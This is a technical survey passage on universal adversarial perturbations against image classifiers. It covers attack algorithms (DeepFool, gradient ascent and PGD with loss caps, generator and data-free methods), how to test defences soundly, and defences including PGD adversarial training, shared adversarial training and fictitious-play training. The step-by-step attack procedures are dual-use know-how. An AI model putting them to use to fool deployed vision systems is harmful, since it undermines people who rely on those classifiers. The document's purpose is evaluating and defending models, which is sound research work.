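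That argument applies to a network with fixed weights, but retraining can change which directions the network uses. In the MNIST experiments of Gupta and colleagues, random vectors from the five main shared directions changed 36% of an ordinary network's labels but only 1.7% after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues measured a loss of less than two points in clean accuracy, which suggests that universal resistance need not greatly reduce accuracy on clean images.

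### Two ways to compute a pattern

The 2017 algorithm builds the pattern one image at a time. If the current pattern does not fool the network on an image, the algorithm adds the smallest further change that does. It finds this change with an attack called DeepFool, which treats the nearby decision boundaries as flat. DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing the gap between two class scores by the length of the difference between their gradients. It then moves the image to the nearest boundary and repeats the process until the label changes.

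Each step suits one image and may undo what earlier steps achieved on others. Shafahi and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that the procedure will ever reach its goal. They replaced it with stochastic gradient ascent on the average loss:

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Take a batch of images, for example 128, and add δ to all of them.
3. Compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to δ.
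4. Move δ a small step in the direction that raises the loss. Plain gradient ascent adds a multiple of the gradient, while PGD moves every pixel value by the same amount and uses only the gradient's sign.
5. Clip δ to the budget and take the next batch.

Averaging over a batch of images favours changes that raise the loss on many of them. It is also much faster than the DeepFool method, because each batch needs one gradient computation and no inner search. Ten passes over 5,000 images on the ImageNet network Inception-V1 took 482 seconds with Shafahi and colleagues' method and 9,856 seconds with DeepFool.

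Other attackers train a second network, a generator, to turn random numbers into universal perturbations while the target's weights stay fixed. Data-free methods don't use the target's training images. Fast Feature Fool, an early example, looks for a pattern that makes the outputs of every layer as high as possible. It changed 47.1% of VGG-16's labels, according to the comparison table in the survey by Zhang and colleagues. Zhang, Benz and colleagues found that images act like noise, so they used unrelated photographs in place of the training data and reached 92.2%, close to the 94.3% they got with ImageNet's own pictures.

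### Why attackers cap the loss

The cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so one image can dominate the average. Suppose an attacker has ten images and two candidate patterns:

| | Loss on image 1 | Loss on each of images 2 to 10 | Average | Average with a cap of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern u | 50 | 0.1 | 5.09 | 0.99 |
| Pattern v | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A loss of 0.1 means that the classifier still gives the true class a probability of about 90%, so u fools it on only one image. A loss of 3 leaves the true class with 5%. With ten classes, some other class must then have a higher probability, so v fools the classifier on all ten images. An attack that maximises the plain average loss would still choose u. If every loss above 9 is counted as 9, the attack chooses v instead. The cap also makes the gradient zero for any image whose loss is above 9, so further steps depend on the other images.

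Shafahi and colleagues compared a loss cap of 9 with no cap on Inception-V3, using five random sets of training images, and the capped attack did more damage. Mummadi and colleagues used a much lower cap, about 1.6, which an image reaches when the probability of its true class falls to 20%. This lower cap can stop the attack from working on an image that the classifier still labels correctly, because a true class with a probability of 19% may still rank first. A cap of 9 avoids this problem with 1,000 classes, since any loss above 6.9 then means an error. Targeted attacks do not need a cap for this purpose, because they lower the loss for the target label, which cannot fall below zero.

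### One network, several results

Shafahi and colleagues ran several attacks on the same undefended networks, with ε = 8 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 10 on ImageNet:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet (CIFAR-10) | 95.2% | Plain gradient ascent | 42.56% |
| | | DeepFool method | 20.0% |
| | | PGD | 13.79% |
| | | Adam | 13.30% |
| | | Gradient ascent with momentum | 13.08% |
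| Inception-V1 (ImageNet) | 69.7% | DeepFool method | 40.7% |
| | | Stochastic gradient method | 19.8% |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 70.9% | DeepFool method | 36.0% |
| | | Stochastic gradient method | 22.5% |

Momentum carries part of each step over into the next, and Adam is a common optimiser that also adjusts the step size for each pixel value separately. The four gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 differed only in the rule they used to update the perturbation. The 42.56% accuracy therefore mostly reflects an incomplete attack and is a poor measure of the network's robustness. The strongest attack in the same paper reduced accuracy to 9.2%, lower even than the 13%.

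In the ImageNet rows, both methods used the same 5,000 images and ten passes, which may be too few for the DeepFool method. In the 2017 experiments, that method used 10,000 images with no fixed number of passes and changed 78.9% of the labels given by GoogLeNet, another name for Inception-V1. That result is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 40.7%, so the gap between the two attacks probably reflects the short run as well as the weaker algorithm. Whatever the cause, a defender who reported only the 40.7% would have claimed twice the accuracy that remains under the better attack.

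Changing the attack doesn't necessarily change how defences rank. Mummadi and colleagues tested the same trained networks with a PGD attack and with the DeepFool method, and the broad order was the same. Their shared adversarial training did better than the earlier defences under both.

The number of images also matters, but how much depends on the attack. Shafahi and colleagues' gradient attack on Inception-V3 improved markedly once they used more images than there are classes. They made more passes over smaller sets (100 for 500 images, compared with 10 for the largest sets), so the improvement must have come from the variety of images. The singular-vector attack needs far fewer images. Khrulkov and Oseledets changed 56% of VGG-19's labels with 16.

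A pattern computed from very few images by direct optimisation may hardly be universal. Park and colleagues repeated their training experiment with patterns computed from image sets of different sizes. The new network's accuracy was 74.5% with one image per pattern, 34.3% with 16 and 19.1% with 256, so the patterns only gradually stopped resembling per-image perturbations as the sets grew. A defence that withstands patterns computed from a handful of images may still fail against one computed from thousands.

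### Searching for the smallest budget

Mummadi and colleagues used a binary search to find the smallest ε at which a pattern causes 75% errors. They began with the range from 0 to 255 and ran the attack at the midpoint. If it found such a pattern, they continued in the lower half, and otherwise in the upper half. Ten halvings narrow the range to about a quarter of one brightness level. Each attack on CIFAR-10 took 200 PGD steps of decreasing size.

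The search makes sense because any pattern that fits a small budget also fits a larger one, so the worst possible damage never falls as ε grows. If the attack succeeds at ε = 15, a harmful pattern of that size exists, and the true threshold is 15 or lower. Failure at 14 doesn't prove that no such pattern exists, because the attack may have missed it, and a stronger attack might succeed at 9. The figure is therefore an upper bound on the classifier's resistance, and only a better attack or a mathematical proof can make the estimate more precise. An early failure can also confine the search to the upper half of the range, so that it never returns to smaller budgets.

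The bound also has some statistical uncertainty, because Mummadi and colleagues checked each CIFAR-10 pattern on 512 test images. With that many images, a 75% error rate has a margin of nearly four points either way. The 75% threshold also represents different amounts of damage on different data. To reach it, errors must rise by 68 percentage points in a CIFAR-10 network that starts at 7%, but by 53 points in an ImageNet network that starts at 22%.

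### What a sound test now includes

These results set minimum requirements for a test that uses gradients. The tester should compute a new pattern against the finished defence, using more images than there are classes. The attack should use momentum, Adam or PGD, with the loss capped if it is untargeted. It should run until more steps stop helping, and it should be repeated from several random starting patterns, since the survey by Zhang and colleagues notes that repeated random starts can make PGD more successful. The tester should then measure the final result on images that were not used to compute the pattern.

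It is also useful to test a defence with patterns made on other networks, because some defences distort the gradients that a direct attack needs. In the 2025 comparison in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, the new method's pattern transferred from AlexNet to VGG-16 far better than the 2017 method's, so the older transferred patterns alone are an easy test.

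Another way to check a defended network is to attack it without using gradients. If this does more damage than a gradient attack with the same budget, the gradients are probably misleading. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind, which keeps a population of candidate patterns, combines the most successful ones, changes some values at random and repeats. After 64 rounds, accuracy had fallen from 69.8% to 40.6% on GoogLeNet, from 76.1% to 30.9% on ResNet-50 and from 81.1% to 58.2% on ViT-B/16, a newer type of network called a vision transformer.

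The GoogLeNet figure is not comparable with the DeepFool method's 40.7%, although the two are almost identical. Wang and colleagues penalised the pattern's overall size and tightened the limit during the search, whereas Shafahi and colleagues capped the change to each pixel value at ε = 10.

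## How well does training on per-image perturbations protect against shared ones?

Networks trained on per-image perturbations resist universal perturbations of the same size very well. In tests on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, a universal attack lowered the accuracy of such networks by about one point, while ordinary networks lost 74 to 86 points. Training on per-image perturbations also reduced clean accuracy by 8 to 11 points compared with ordinary training. The method is harder to use on ImageNet, because universal attacks there usually allow perturbations of size 10, and per-image perturbations of that size are very hard to resist. Shared adversarial training computes one perturbation for a whole group of images, which weakens the attack used in training and recovers part of the lost clean accuracy.

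### Seven steps for every image

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8. For each batch of images, the procedure is:

1. For every image, draw a random perturbation with values between −8 and 8.
2. Add it to the image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Raise each pixel value by 2 if its gradient is positive and lower it by 2 if its gradient is negative.
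4. Clip the total change to the range from −8 to 8.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the perturbation has moved seven times.
6. Hold the perturbed images fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula:

δ ← clip(δ + 2 × sign(gradient), −8, 8)

Suppose the random start changes one pixel value by −5 and the gradient stays positive throughout. Six steps of 2 then raise the change to 7. The seventh would raise it to 9, but clipping limits it to 8. Seven steps can move the change by 14 of the 16 levels between −8 and 8, so the change can reach almost any allowed value from any start.

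Each image gets a new random start every time it comes up in training, so the network trains on many different perturbations of the same picture. For this reason, Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in trying several starts within one batch. Larger networks trained against the same attack had lower loss on perturbed images, and their main CIFAR-10 network was ten times as wide as the standard version.

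This network labelled 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, but perturbations computed on other networks did less harm. Accuracy was 86.0% with perturbations from an ordinarily trained copy and 64.2% with perturbations from a second adversarially trained copy.

Seven steps per image make training slow, so many researchers have tried to use only one. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (Gui, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) studies the main danger of this shortcut, catastrophic overfitting. In one of the paper's CIFAR-10 runs, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from a peak of 43% to 1% by the end of training, while clean accuracy rose from 83% to 90%. By then, the one-step attack no longer produced harmful perturbations. When the network misclassified a clean image, the perturbation usually changed the prediction to the correct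 class. Because the network did well on the perturbations it trained on, only a stronger attack could reveal the failure.

Gui and colleagues changed the starting perturbation, the labels and the loss to prevent this collapse. Their one-step method reached 57.6% accuracy under the ten-step attack and 83.2% on clean images. All of these results are for per-image attacks.

### Most of the loss is on clean images

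The top row of the table below shows the results when Shafahi and colleagues attacked a PGD-trained Wide ResNet with universal perturbations. The other rows come from *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which also used CIFAR-100, a dataset of equally small pictures in 100 classes. Both groups trained with seven PGD steps and set ε = 8 in training and testing.

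| Dataset and network | Ordinary training: clean | Ordinary training: universal attack | PGD training: clean | PGD training: universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.2% | 9.2% | 87.25% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.9% | 20.9% | 83.8% | 82.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 96.2% | 20.2% | 86.8% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 76.5% | 6.6% | 56.2% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 81.9% | 5.4% | 60.5% | 59.8% |

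No universal attack lowered a PGD-trained network's accuracy by more than 1.5 points. The training itself lowered clean accuracy by 8 to 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 to 21 on CIFAR-100. Benz and colleagues rank PGD training last among the adversarial training methods they compared because it left the lowest accuracy under universal attack, but nearly all of that shortfall existed before the attack.

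Training on per-image perturbations protects against shared ones much better than the ordering of the risks guarantees. The guarantee covers only images that survive every per-image perturbation, which were at most 45.8% of test images for Mądry and colleagues' network. Shafahi and colleagues' network, trained in the same way and with almost the same clean accuracy, was still 86.1% accurate under universal attack. So for about 40% of the images, some per-image perturbation fools the network but the shared one did not. After this training, the weaknesses of different images apparently have little in common.

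Misleading gradients probably don't explain the small drop, because gradient-based per-image attacks greatly reduce the accuracy of networks trained this way.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that every error counts the same and a share q of the images carries the universal pattern. The accuracy of the two WRN-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 would then be

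ordinary training: 96.2 − 76.0q

PGD training: 86.8 − 0.7q

The two error rates are equal at q = 0.125, so the ordinary network makes fewer errors overall if fewer than one image in eight carries the pattern. On CIFAR-100 the break-even share is 28%. A defender may still prefer the PGD-trained network when attacks are rare, because errors caused by an attacker can be more harmful than accidental ones.

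Shafahi and colleagues' network trained with a one-step attack had 91.4% clean accuracy, four points more than the PGD-trained one, but a universal attack reduced its accuracy to 51.0%. It lost little clean accuracy because the attack used in training was weaker.

### The problem of larger budgets on ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, the same perturbation budget suits both per-image and shared attacks, but Shafahi and colleagues saw no way to train an ImageNet classifier to resist per-image attacks at ε = 10. With that budget, an attacker can change a large image in many ways, and many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are similar enough to be confused.

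Computing time adds to the difficulty. An ImageNet image at the usual size has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 one. Shafahi and colleagues' ordinary ImageNet schedule makes 90 passes through the training images. Adding seven PGD steps to each update would require about as many gradient computations as 720 ordinary passes.

Researchers have since made per-image training work on ImageNet, but with a budget of 4. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 30 ImageNet models at this budget on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of adversarially trained networks. RobustBench tests them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four per-image attacks. The best model's accuracy was 78.8% on clean images and 62.1% under attack. On average, the models' clean accuracy was 8.5 points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same architecture.

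The mean clean accuracy of models on the leaderboard rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, the year of the newest model. In November 2026, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) still used four networks trained at ε = 4 as examples of the state of the art. The strongest, a Swin-L transformer with 197 million weights, had 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. Both figures come from a sample of 1,000 images and have a margin of error of about three points either way, so 62.3% is not a real improvement on the 62.1% that Bunzel reports.

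The other networks in Reznik and colleagues' comparison suggest that network size still matters. A ResNet-101 with 45 million weights reached 42.2% under the same attack, 20 percentage points below the Swin-L. The two networks differ in architecture and training schedule as well as size, so size may not explain the whole gap.

Budgets are even smaller for models that learn from images and captions together. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) adapts one such model, CLIP, by training on two-step perturbations with ε = 1. Accuracy under attack at that budget, averaged over several datasets and attacks, was 35.6% with the basic method and 38.4% with added regularisation.

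A model's accuracy under per-image attacks is a lower bound on its accuracy under universal attacks, but only up to the perturbation size tested. If AutoAttack finds nearly the worst perturbation for each image, the best RobustBench model would keep at least about 62% accuracy under any universal perturbation with ε = 4, but this result gives no guarantee at ε = 10.

### One perturbation for a group of images

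Per-image training prepares a network for an attacker who sees each image before perturbing it, which a universal attacker can't do. Mummadi and colleagues therefore weakened the attacker used in training. Their method, shared adversarial training, splits each batch into groups, such as two groups of 64 from a batch of 128. PGD computes a single perturbation for each group from the average of its images' gradients. Training then adds that perturbation to every image in the group and updates the network's weights.

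The whole batch needs only two perturbations. Groups of 8 would need 16, and groups of 1, which is ordinary PGD training, would need 128.

Averaging the gradients forces a compromise between the images. Suppose the gradients for one pixel value in a group of four images are +3, −1, −1 and −0.5. Per-image PGD would raise the value in the first image and lower it in the other three. The average is +0.125, so the shared perturbation raises it in all four, although this helps the attack on only the first. If the first image's loss is above the attack's loss cap, that image is left out of the average. The average is then negative, so the perturbation lowers the value, which helps the attack on the other three.

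Sharing perturbations adds almost no training time, because every step still runs all 128 images through the network once and the averaging takes negligible time by comparison. Mummadi and colleagues measured the same time per pass through the data for shared and standard adversarial training. Benz and colleagues describe shared training as 20 times slower than ordinary training, but the CIFAR-10 set-up, with four PGD steps per batch, should need only about five times the work.

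### From group size 1 to the full batch

Let R(s) be the average loss when the attacker chooses the worst perturbation for each group of s images. For a batch of 128, Mummadi and colleagues show that

per-image risk = R(1) ≥ R(2) ≥ R(4) ≥ … ≥ R(128) ≥ universal risk

Each larger group must consist of two smaller ones. An attacker could use the perturbation chosen for a group of four on both pairs within it and do the same damage, so choosing separately for each pair can do at least as much. The last inequality holds for a similar reason, because an attacker who chooses a new perturbation for every batch could choose the same one each time.

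Four images and two patterns, p and q, show how the bound tightens:

| | Loss under p | Loss under q |
|---|---|---|
| Image A | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Image B | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Image C | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Image D | 0.2 | 1.4 |

A per-image attacker uses p on A and q on the other images, for an average loss of 1.7. If A and B must share a pattern, and C and D must share one too, the attacker does best with p on the first pair (an average loss of 1.2) and q on the second (1.6), which gives 1.4 overall. If all four images must share one pattern, the best choice is q and the average loss is 1.25. That would be the universal risk if these were the only images.

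Training with larger groups therefore minimises a quantity closer to the one the defender cares about. The chain holds only if the attacker finds the worst perturbation for every group, which a few PGD steps can't guarantee. A perturbation made for 64 images may also be too specific to them and work less well on others. In preliminary experiments, Mummadi and colleagues found little further benefit from groups larger than 64.

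### Better clean accuracy at the same training budget

For CIFAR-10, Mummadi and colleagues started with a normally trained ResNet-20 that had 93.25% accuracy on clean images. They retrained it with all 108 combinations of three group sizes (1, 8 and 64), nine training budgets from 2 to 26, and four values of the weight σ, which balances the loss on perturbed images against the loss on clean ones. For each network, they then searched for the smallest universal perturbation that caused an error rate of 75%.

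An attacker needed a budget of 14.9 against the original network. With groups of 64, the best network that kept the original clean accuracy raised this to 22.7, and another with 90% clean accuracy raised it to 44.1. These networks all had σ = 0.7:

| Images per perturbation | Budget in training | Clean accuracy | Budget needed for 75% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 89.07% | 42.08 |
| 1 | 14 | 78.75% | 54.04 |
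| 8 | 14 | 85.70% | 45.07 |
| 64 | 4 | 92.81% | 23.91 |
| 64 | 14 | 89.94% | 44.08 |

At a training budget of 14, per-image training gave the greatest resistance, but clean accuracy was 11 points lower than with groups of 64. Sharing perturbations reduces the clean accuracy lost per unit of training budget, so the defender can use a larger budget. The network trained with groups of 64 and a budget of 14 had slightly better clean accuracy and slightly more resistance than the per-image network trained with a budget of 4.

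Mummadi and colleagues estimate that, at equal clean accuracy, training on shared perturbations has an advantage of about 5 units of ε over per-image training, and they call standard adversarial training "surprisingly effective". The gap varies between pairs of networks. At about 91.6% clean accuracy, the threshold was 38.1 when groups of 64 images shared a perturbation and 31.6 with per-image training, a gap of 6.5. Near 89%, the gap was only about 2. Training with groups of 8 did about as well as per-image training.

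They also retrained a network on precomputed universal perturbations, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had done in 2017. This method did worse than every form of adversarial training they tried and took more than 16 times as long per pass through the data.

### A smaller advantage on ImageNet

The ImageNet experiment used photographs from 200 classes at full resolution, with about 259,000 for training and 10,000 for validation. Mummadi and colleagues retrained a Wide ResNet on individual images and on groups of 32, with five PGD steps per batch. These networks trained only on perturbed images (σ = 1), apart from the ordinary one in the top row:

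| Images per perturbation | Budget in training | Clean accuracy | Budget needed for 75% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | – | 77.57% | 8.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 71.84% | 23.90 |
| 1 | 10 | 63.51% | 27.89 |
| 32 | 2 | 77.41% | 14.94 |
| 32 | 10 | 72.74% | 25.64 |

Sharing perturbations during training raised the threshold from 8.4 to about 15 with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and to 25.64 with a loss of just under five points. Per-image training with a budget of 10 reached a slightly higher threshold but lost 14 points. The same kind of accuracy loss made larger budgets unattractive on ImageNet, although the training did not collapse on 200 classes.

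A defender can avoid most of this loss of clean accuracy by training on smaller per-image perturbations. With a budget of 4, standard adversarial training came within one percentage point of the best shared result on clean accuracy and within two units of ε on robustness. Mummadi and colleagues claim a clear advantage for training on shared perturbations only between 67% and 74% clean accuracy. Above that range, the methods were about level. One network trained on per-image perturbations had 74.83% clean accuracy and a threshold of 20.17, while one trained on shared perturbations had 75.22% and 19.67.

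The per-image network trained with a budget of 4 reached 75% errors only when the universal perturbation was nearly six times that size. The result was similar on CIFAR-10, where one network trained on per-image perturbations of 8 had a threshold of 50.55. Resistance to universal perturbations can extend well beyond the training budget. The robust ImageNet models of 2026 also trained at ε = 4, so they may withstand universal perturbations of 10 better than their per-image scores guarantee. AutoAttack does not measure this.

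Training also changed what successful perturbations look like. They resembled fine noise against the undefended CIFAR-10 network but had large shapes, some like objects, against the most resistant networks. One of these completely hid the cat in a test picture. A person could not name the animal at that perturbation size either, so very high thresholds are weak evidence of whether a classifier makes mistakes that people would not.

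The undefended ImageNet network assigned almost every perturbed image to the same class, while the adversarially trained networks spread their errors over many classes. On street scenes, Mummadi and colleagues observed that training on shared perturbations gives weaker resistance to per-image attacks.

### What the tests could have missed

The thresholds vary in ways that the training settings do not explain. On CIFAR-10, with per-image training and σ = 0.5, they were 55.78, 93.27 and 63.75 for training budgets of 18, 22 and 26. On ImageNet, one series fell from 23.90 to 13.94 as the training budget rose from 6 to 10. Some of this variation may come from the training and some from attacks that failed to find a good pattern. A 5-unit advantage of one network over another is therefore weak evidence. The evidence for sharing perturbations on CIFAR-10 comes from the whole set of networks, where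 groups of 64 gave the best combinations of clean accuracy and resistance.

Choosing the best of many networks can also make a method look better than it is. Mummadi and colleagues chose the best CIFAR-10 combinations using the same 512 test images on which they measured the thresholds. Some of those networks were probably selected partly by chance, and testing them on a second set of images would show how much. The ImageNet tests used all 10,000 validation images, but each attack had only 20 steps, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10. A longer attack might have found smaller perturbations.

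All these tests used attacks that depend on the network's gradients, and experience with per-image attacks shows why more variety would help. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) notes that AutoAttack's inventors re-tested 49 defences and found lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one, with a drop of more than 10 points for 13 of them. PGD training has a better record than most defences. Benz and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was the only method they knew of that strong white-box attacks had not broken. But that record is for per-image attacks, and it doesn't show that the universal attacks in these tests came close to the worst possible pattern.

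The 75% threshold also does not show how much accuracy the shared ImageNet networks keep at ε = 10, so a defender would need to measure it directly.

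## What does treating training as a game between two players add?

The game formulation adds two ideas to adversarial training. The classifier trains against every perturbation the attacker has used so far, not only the newest, and the defender may choose at random among several classifiers, which can lower the worst-case error. Researchers disagree on how much this helps against universal perturbations. In 2018, Pérolat and colleagues found that game-based training protected a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 16, where standard adversarial training did not. Mummadi and colleagues soon tested a version of the same method and found that standard adversarial training gave better clean accuracy and resistance. The conflicting results may come more from how each group set up the rival method than from the game itself.

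### Ten stored perturbations

The earliest defence, from 2017, gave the attacker only ten stored perturbations to use in training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F on them for five more passes through the data. Each training image stayed clean with probability one half and otherwise received one of the ten, so each perturbation appeared on about one image in twenty. They kept only the direction of each perturbation and scaled it, image by image, to the smallest size that fooled the network. Adding the stored pattern unscaled led to more overfitting.

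The first round of training on a precomputed set of perturbations lowered the fooling ratio of a new perturbation only from 93.7% to 76.2%, and further rounds with freshly computed sets did not lower it further. Error on clean images rose slightly.

Ten patterns cover only a few of the directions that fool a network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five perturbations for GoogLeNet, shuffling the training images differently each time. Any two had a normalised inner product of at most 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Mummadi and colleagues think the network overfits to the stored set, which stays the same while the weights change.

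### The classifier and the conman

Pérolat and colleagues call the defender in their game the classifier and the attacker the conman. A player's best response is the move that does best against a given move, or mixture of moves, by the opponent. The classifier approximates its best response by training a network on perturbed data, and the conman approximates its best response by computing a universal perturbation.

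A small game shows why it matters what each player responds to. Suppose there are two classifiers and two patterns, with these error rates:

| | Pattern u | Pattern v |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 60% | 10% |
| Classifier 2 | 10% | 60% |

If each player responds only to the opponent's latest move, training can cycle. The attacker responds to classifier 1 with pattern u, the defender switches to classifier 2, the attacker switches to pattern v, and the defender returns to classifier 1. Wherever training stops, the defender has a classifier that mislabels 60% of images under the worse of the two patterns.

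A mixed strategy is a random choice among moves with fixed probabilities. If the defender uses classifier 1 with probability p, the error rate is (10 + 50p)% under u and (60 − 50p)% under v. The higher of these two rates is lowest at p = ½, where both are 35%. Even if the conman knows the probabilities, neither u nor v can push the expected error rate above 35%, provided the defender draws the classifier after the conman has fixed the pattern.

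Fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, is a way to find such mixtures. In round n, Pérolat and colleagues' players choose

conman: ξₙ maximises the average of L(f₀, ξ), …, L(fₙ₋₁, ξ)

classifier: fₙ minimises the average of L(f, ξ₀), …, L(f, ξₙ₋₁)

where L(f, ξ) is the average loss of classifier f on the training images with pattern ξ added, and ξ₀ is the blank pattern. Every past move has the same weight. When play stops, the defence consists of all the classifiers so far, and the defender picks one at random.

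In the small game, suppose that play starts with classifier 1 and pattern u, and that a player with two equally good answers repeats the last move. The past classifiers then form these mixtures:

| Rounds played | Uses of classifier 1 | Uses of classifier 2 | Worst-case error of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 52.9% |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 35% |
| 21 | 15 | 6 | 45.7% |
| 43 | 15 | 28 | 42.6% |

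The mixture reaches the ideal 35% in round 12 and then overshoots, because the average of the conman's past moves takes several more rounds to tip the other way. The peaks exceed 35% by 17.9 points after 7 rounds, 10.7 after 21 and 7.6 after 43, so they shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds.

### What the theory guarantees

In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that the average of each player's past moves converges to an equilibrium in every zero-sum game with finitely many moves. The speed is less reassuring. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, measure the remaining distance by how much the two players together could still gain by switching to their best responses. For a game with m moves on one side and n on the other, the classical analysis bounds this gap by a multiple of

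t^(−1/(m + n − 2))

After t rounds, the bound is 1/√t when each player has two moves, as in the small game. When each has ten moves, the bound is t^(−1/18), so halving it takes 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as many rounds.

Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is always 1/√t. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014) disproved this for the case where ties are broken in the least helpful way. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, then built a game with ten moves per player and no ties after the first round, in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3). Abernethy and colleagues proved that the rate can be slower still by constructing, for every whole number k from 2 upwards, a game with (k + 1)² − 5 moves per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k). In the game with 76 moves per player (k = 8), halving the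 gap takes 256 times as many rounds.

The game for an image classifier is far larger. At ε = 16, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can change by any whole number from −16 to 16, which gives 33³⁰⁷² possible perturbations. The game is technically finite, but it has too many moves for the classical bound to be useful.

The theorem also assumes that each player finds a true best response, but gradient descent on a neural network may stop at a poor one. Its guarantee covers the average of all past moves, not the last classifier on its own. The theorem does not apply at all when network weights and pixel values vary continuously. Meunier and colleagues proved that the per-image game always has approximate mixed equilibria, but their proof doesn't provide a practical way to reach one. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) points out that several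 algorithms for continuous games work only if the moves range over an unconstrained space or a manifold (a smooth surface without edges). Those algorithms don't carry over to this game because the attacker's budget is a hard limit.

### One network in place of many

Exact fictitious play would require storing every past classifier and keeping them all in memory during use. Pérolat and colleagues therefore trained a single network to stand in for the whole collection. Each past classifier fᵢ minimised its own objective Lⁱ, the average loss over the datasets available in round i, and the single network minimises the average of all these objectives:

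(L⁰ + L¹ + … + Lⁿ) / (n + 1)

Write D₀ for the loss on clean images and D₁, D₂ and so on for the loss on images with the first perturbation, the second and so on. For n = 3 the objectives are

L⁰ = D₀

L¹ = D₀

L² = (D₀ + D₁) / 2

L³ = (D₀ + D₁ + D₂) / 3

Adding them up and dividing by 4 gives the weights:

clean images: (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 4 ≈ 0.71

first perturbation: (1/2 + 1/3) / 4 ≈ 0.21

second perturbation: (1/3) / 4 ≈ 0.08

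The newest perturbation counts least because it appears in only one of the four objectives, while the clean images appear in all of them. In general, the newest has a weight of 1/(n(n + 1)), and the imbalance grows:

| n | Clean images | First perturbation | Newest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 21% | 8% |
| 10 | 36% | 18% | 0.9% |
| 45 | 12% | 7% | 0.05% |

The network trains least on the perturbation that has just fooled it, which is the reverse of adversarial training. That perturbation then gains weight for a while. The ninth, for example, rises from 0.9% to 3.7% over ten rounds.

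The approximation also gives up the random choice of classifier. In the small game, a defender who must settle on one classifier again faces a worst case of 60%. A neural network is more flexible and may find weights that resist both u and v, but that benefit comes from the variety of the training data rather than from random choice. In the algorithm that Pérolat and colleagues ran, the conman also computes each new perturbation against only the current network, which replaces the average of the past ones. The resulting method is close to the 2017 retraining, except that it adds one perturbation to the stored set each round and keeps the old ones.

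### The 2018 experiments

Pérolat and colleagues trained a VGG-style network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 16 and on CIFAR-100 with ε = 8, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ε = 24. On CIFAR-10, the conman took 20,000 gradient steps per perturbation, each on a batch of 100 images. Each step averaged the signs of the individual images' gradients. Every image therefore had equal influence on whether to raise or lower a pixel value, and an image with a very high loss could not dominate. Images that the pattern already fooled still influenced the step, which a cap on the loss would prevent.

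Pérolat and colleagues compared fictitious play with ordinary training and with a stronger baseline, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which they ran with equal weight on clean images and images perturbed individually. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave the highest accuracy on clean images, fictitious play slightly lower accuracy, and adversarial training lower still. Fictitious play did best under universal attack. Adversarial training gave no protection, which surprised the researchers, who attributed it to the unusually large perturbation budget. On CIFAR-100, the network trained with fictitious play was almost as accurate under attack as on clean images.

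The paper plots these results over the course of training, so exact comparisons are difficult. It measures each network's accuracy under attack on the latest perturbation, which the conman had just computed against that network and which was not yet in the training data. This is a fair adaptive test in one respect, since the attack targets the current weights. But each round tests only one perturbation, from the same algorithm that supplied the training perturbations, and a different attack might do more damage.

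### The 2019 rebuttal

Mummadi and colleagues ran their own version of fictitious play on CIFAR-10 for 45 passes through the data. Before each pass, they computed one new perturbation with the DeepFool method. During the pass, they drew perturbations at random from all those computed so far, giving them a total weight of 25% and clean images 75%.

They plotted clean accuracy against the smallest universal perturbation that causes a 75% error rate. Every variant of adversarial training, standard or shared, produced some networks that did better than fictitious play on both measures. Under the DeepFool attack with ε = 20, however, they claim an advantage over fictitious play only for shared training with groups of 64 images.

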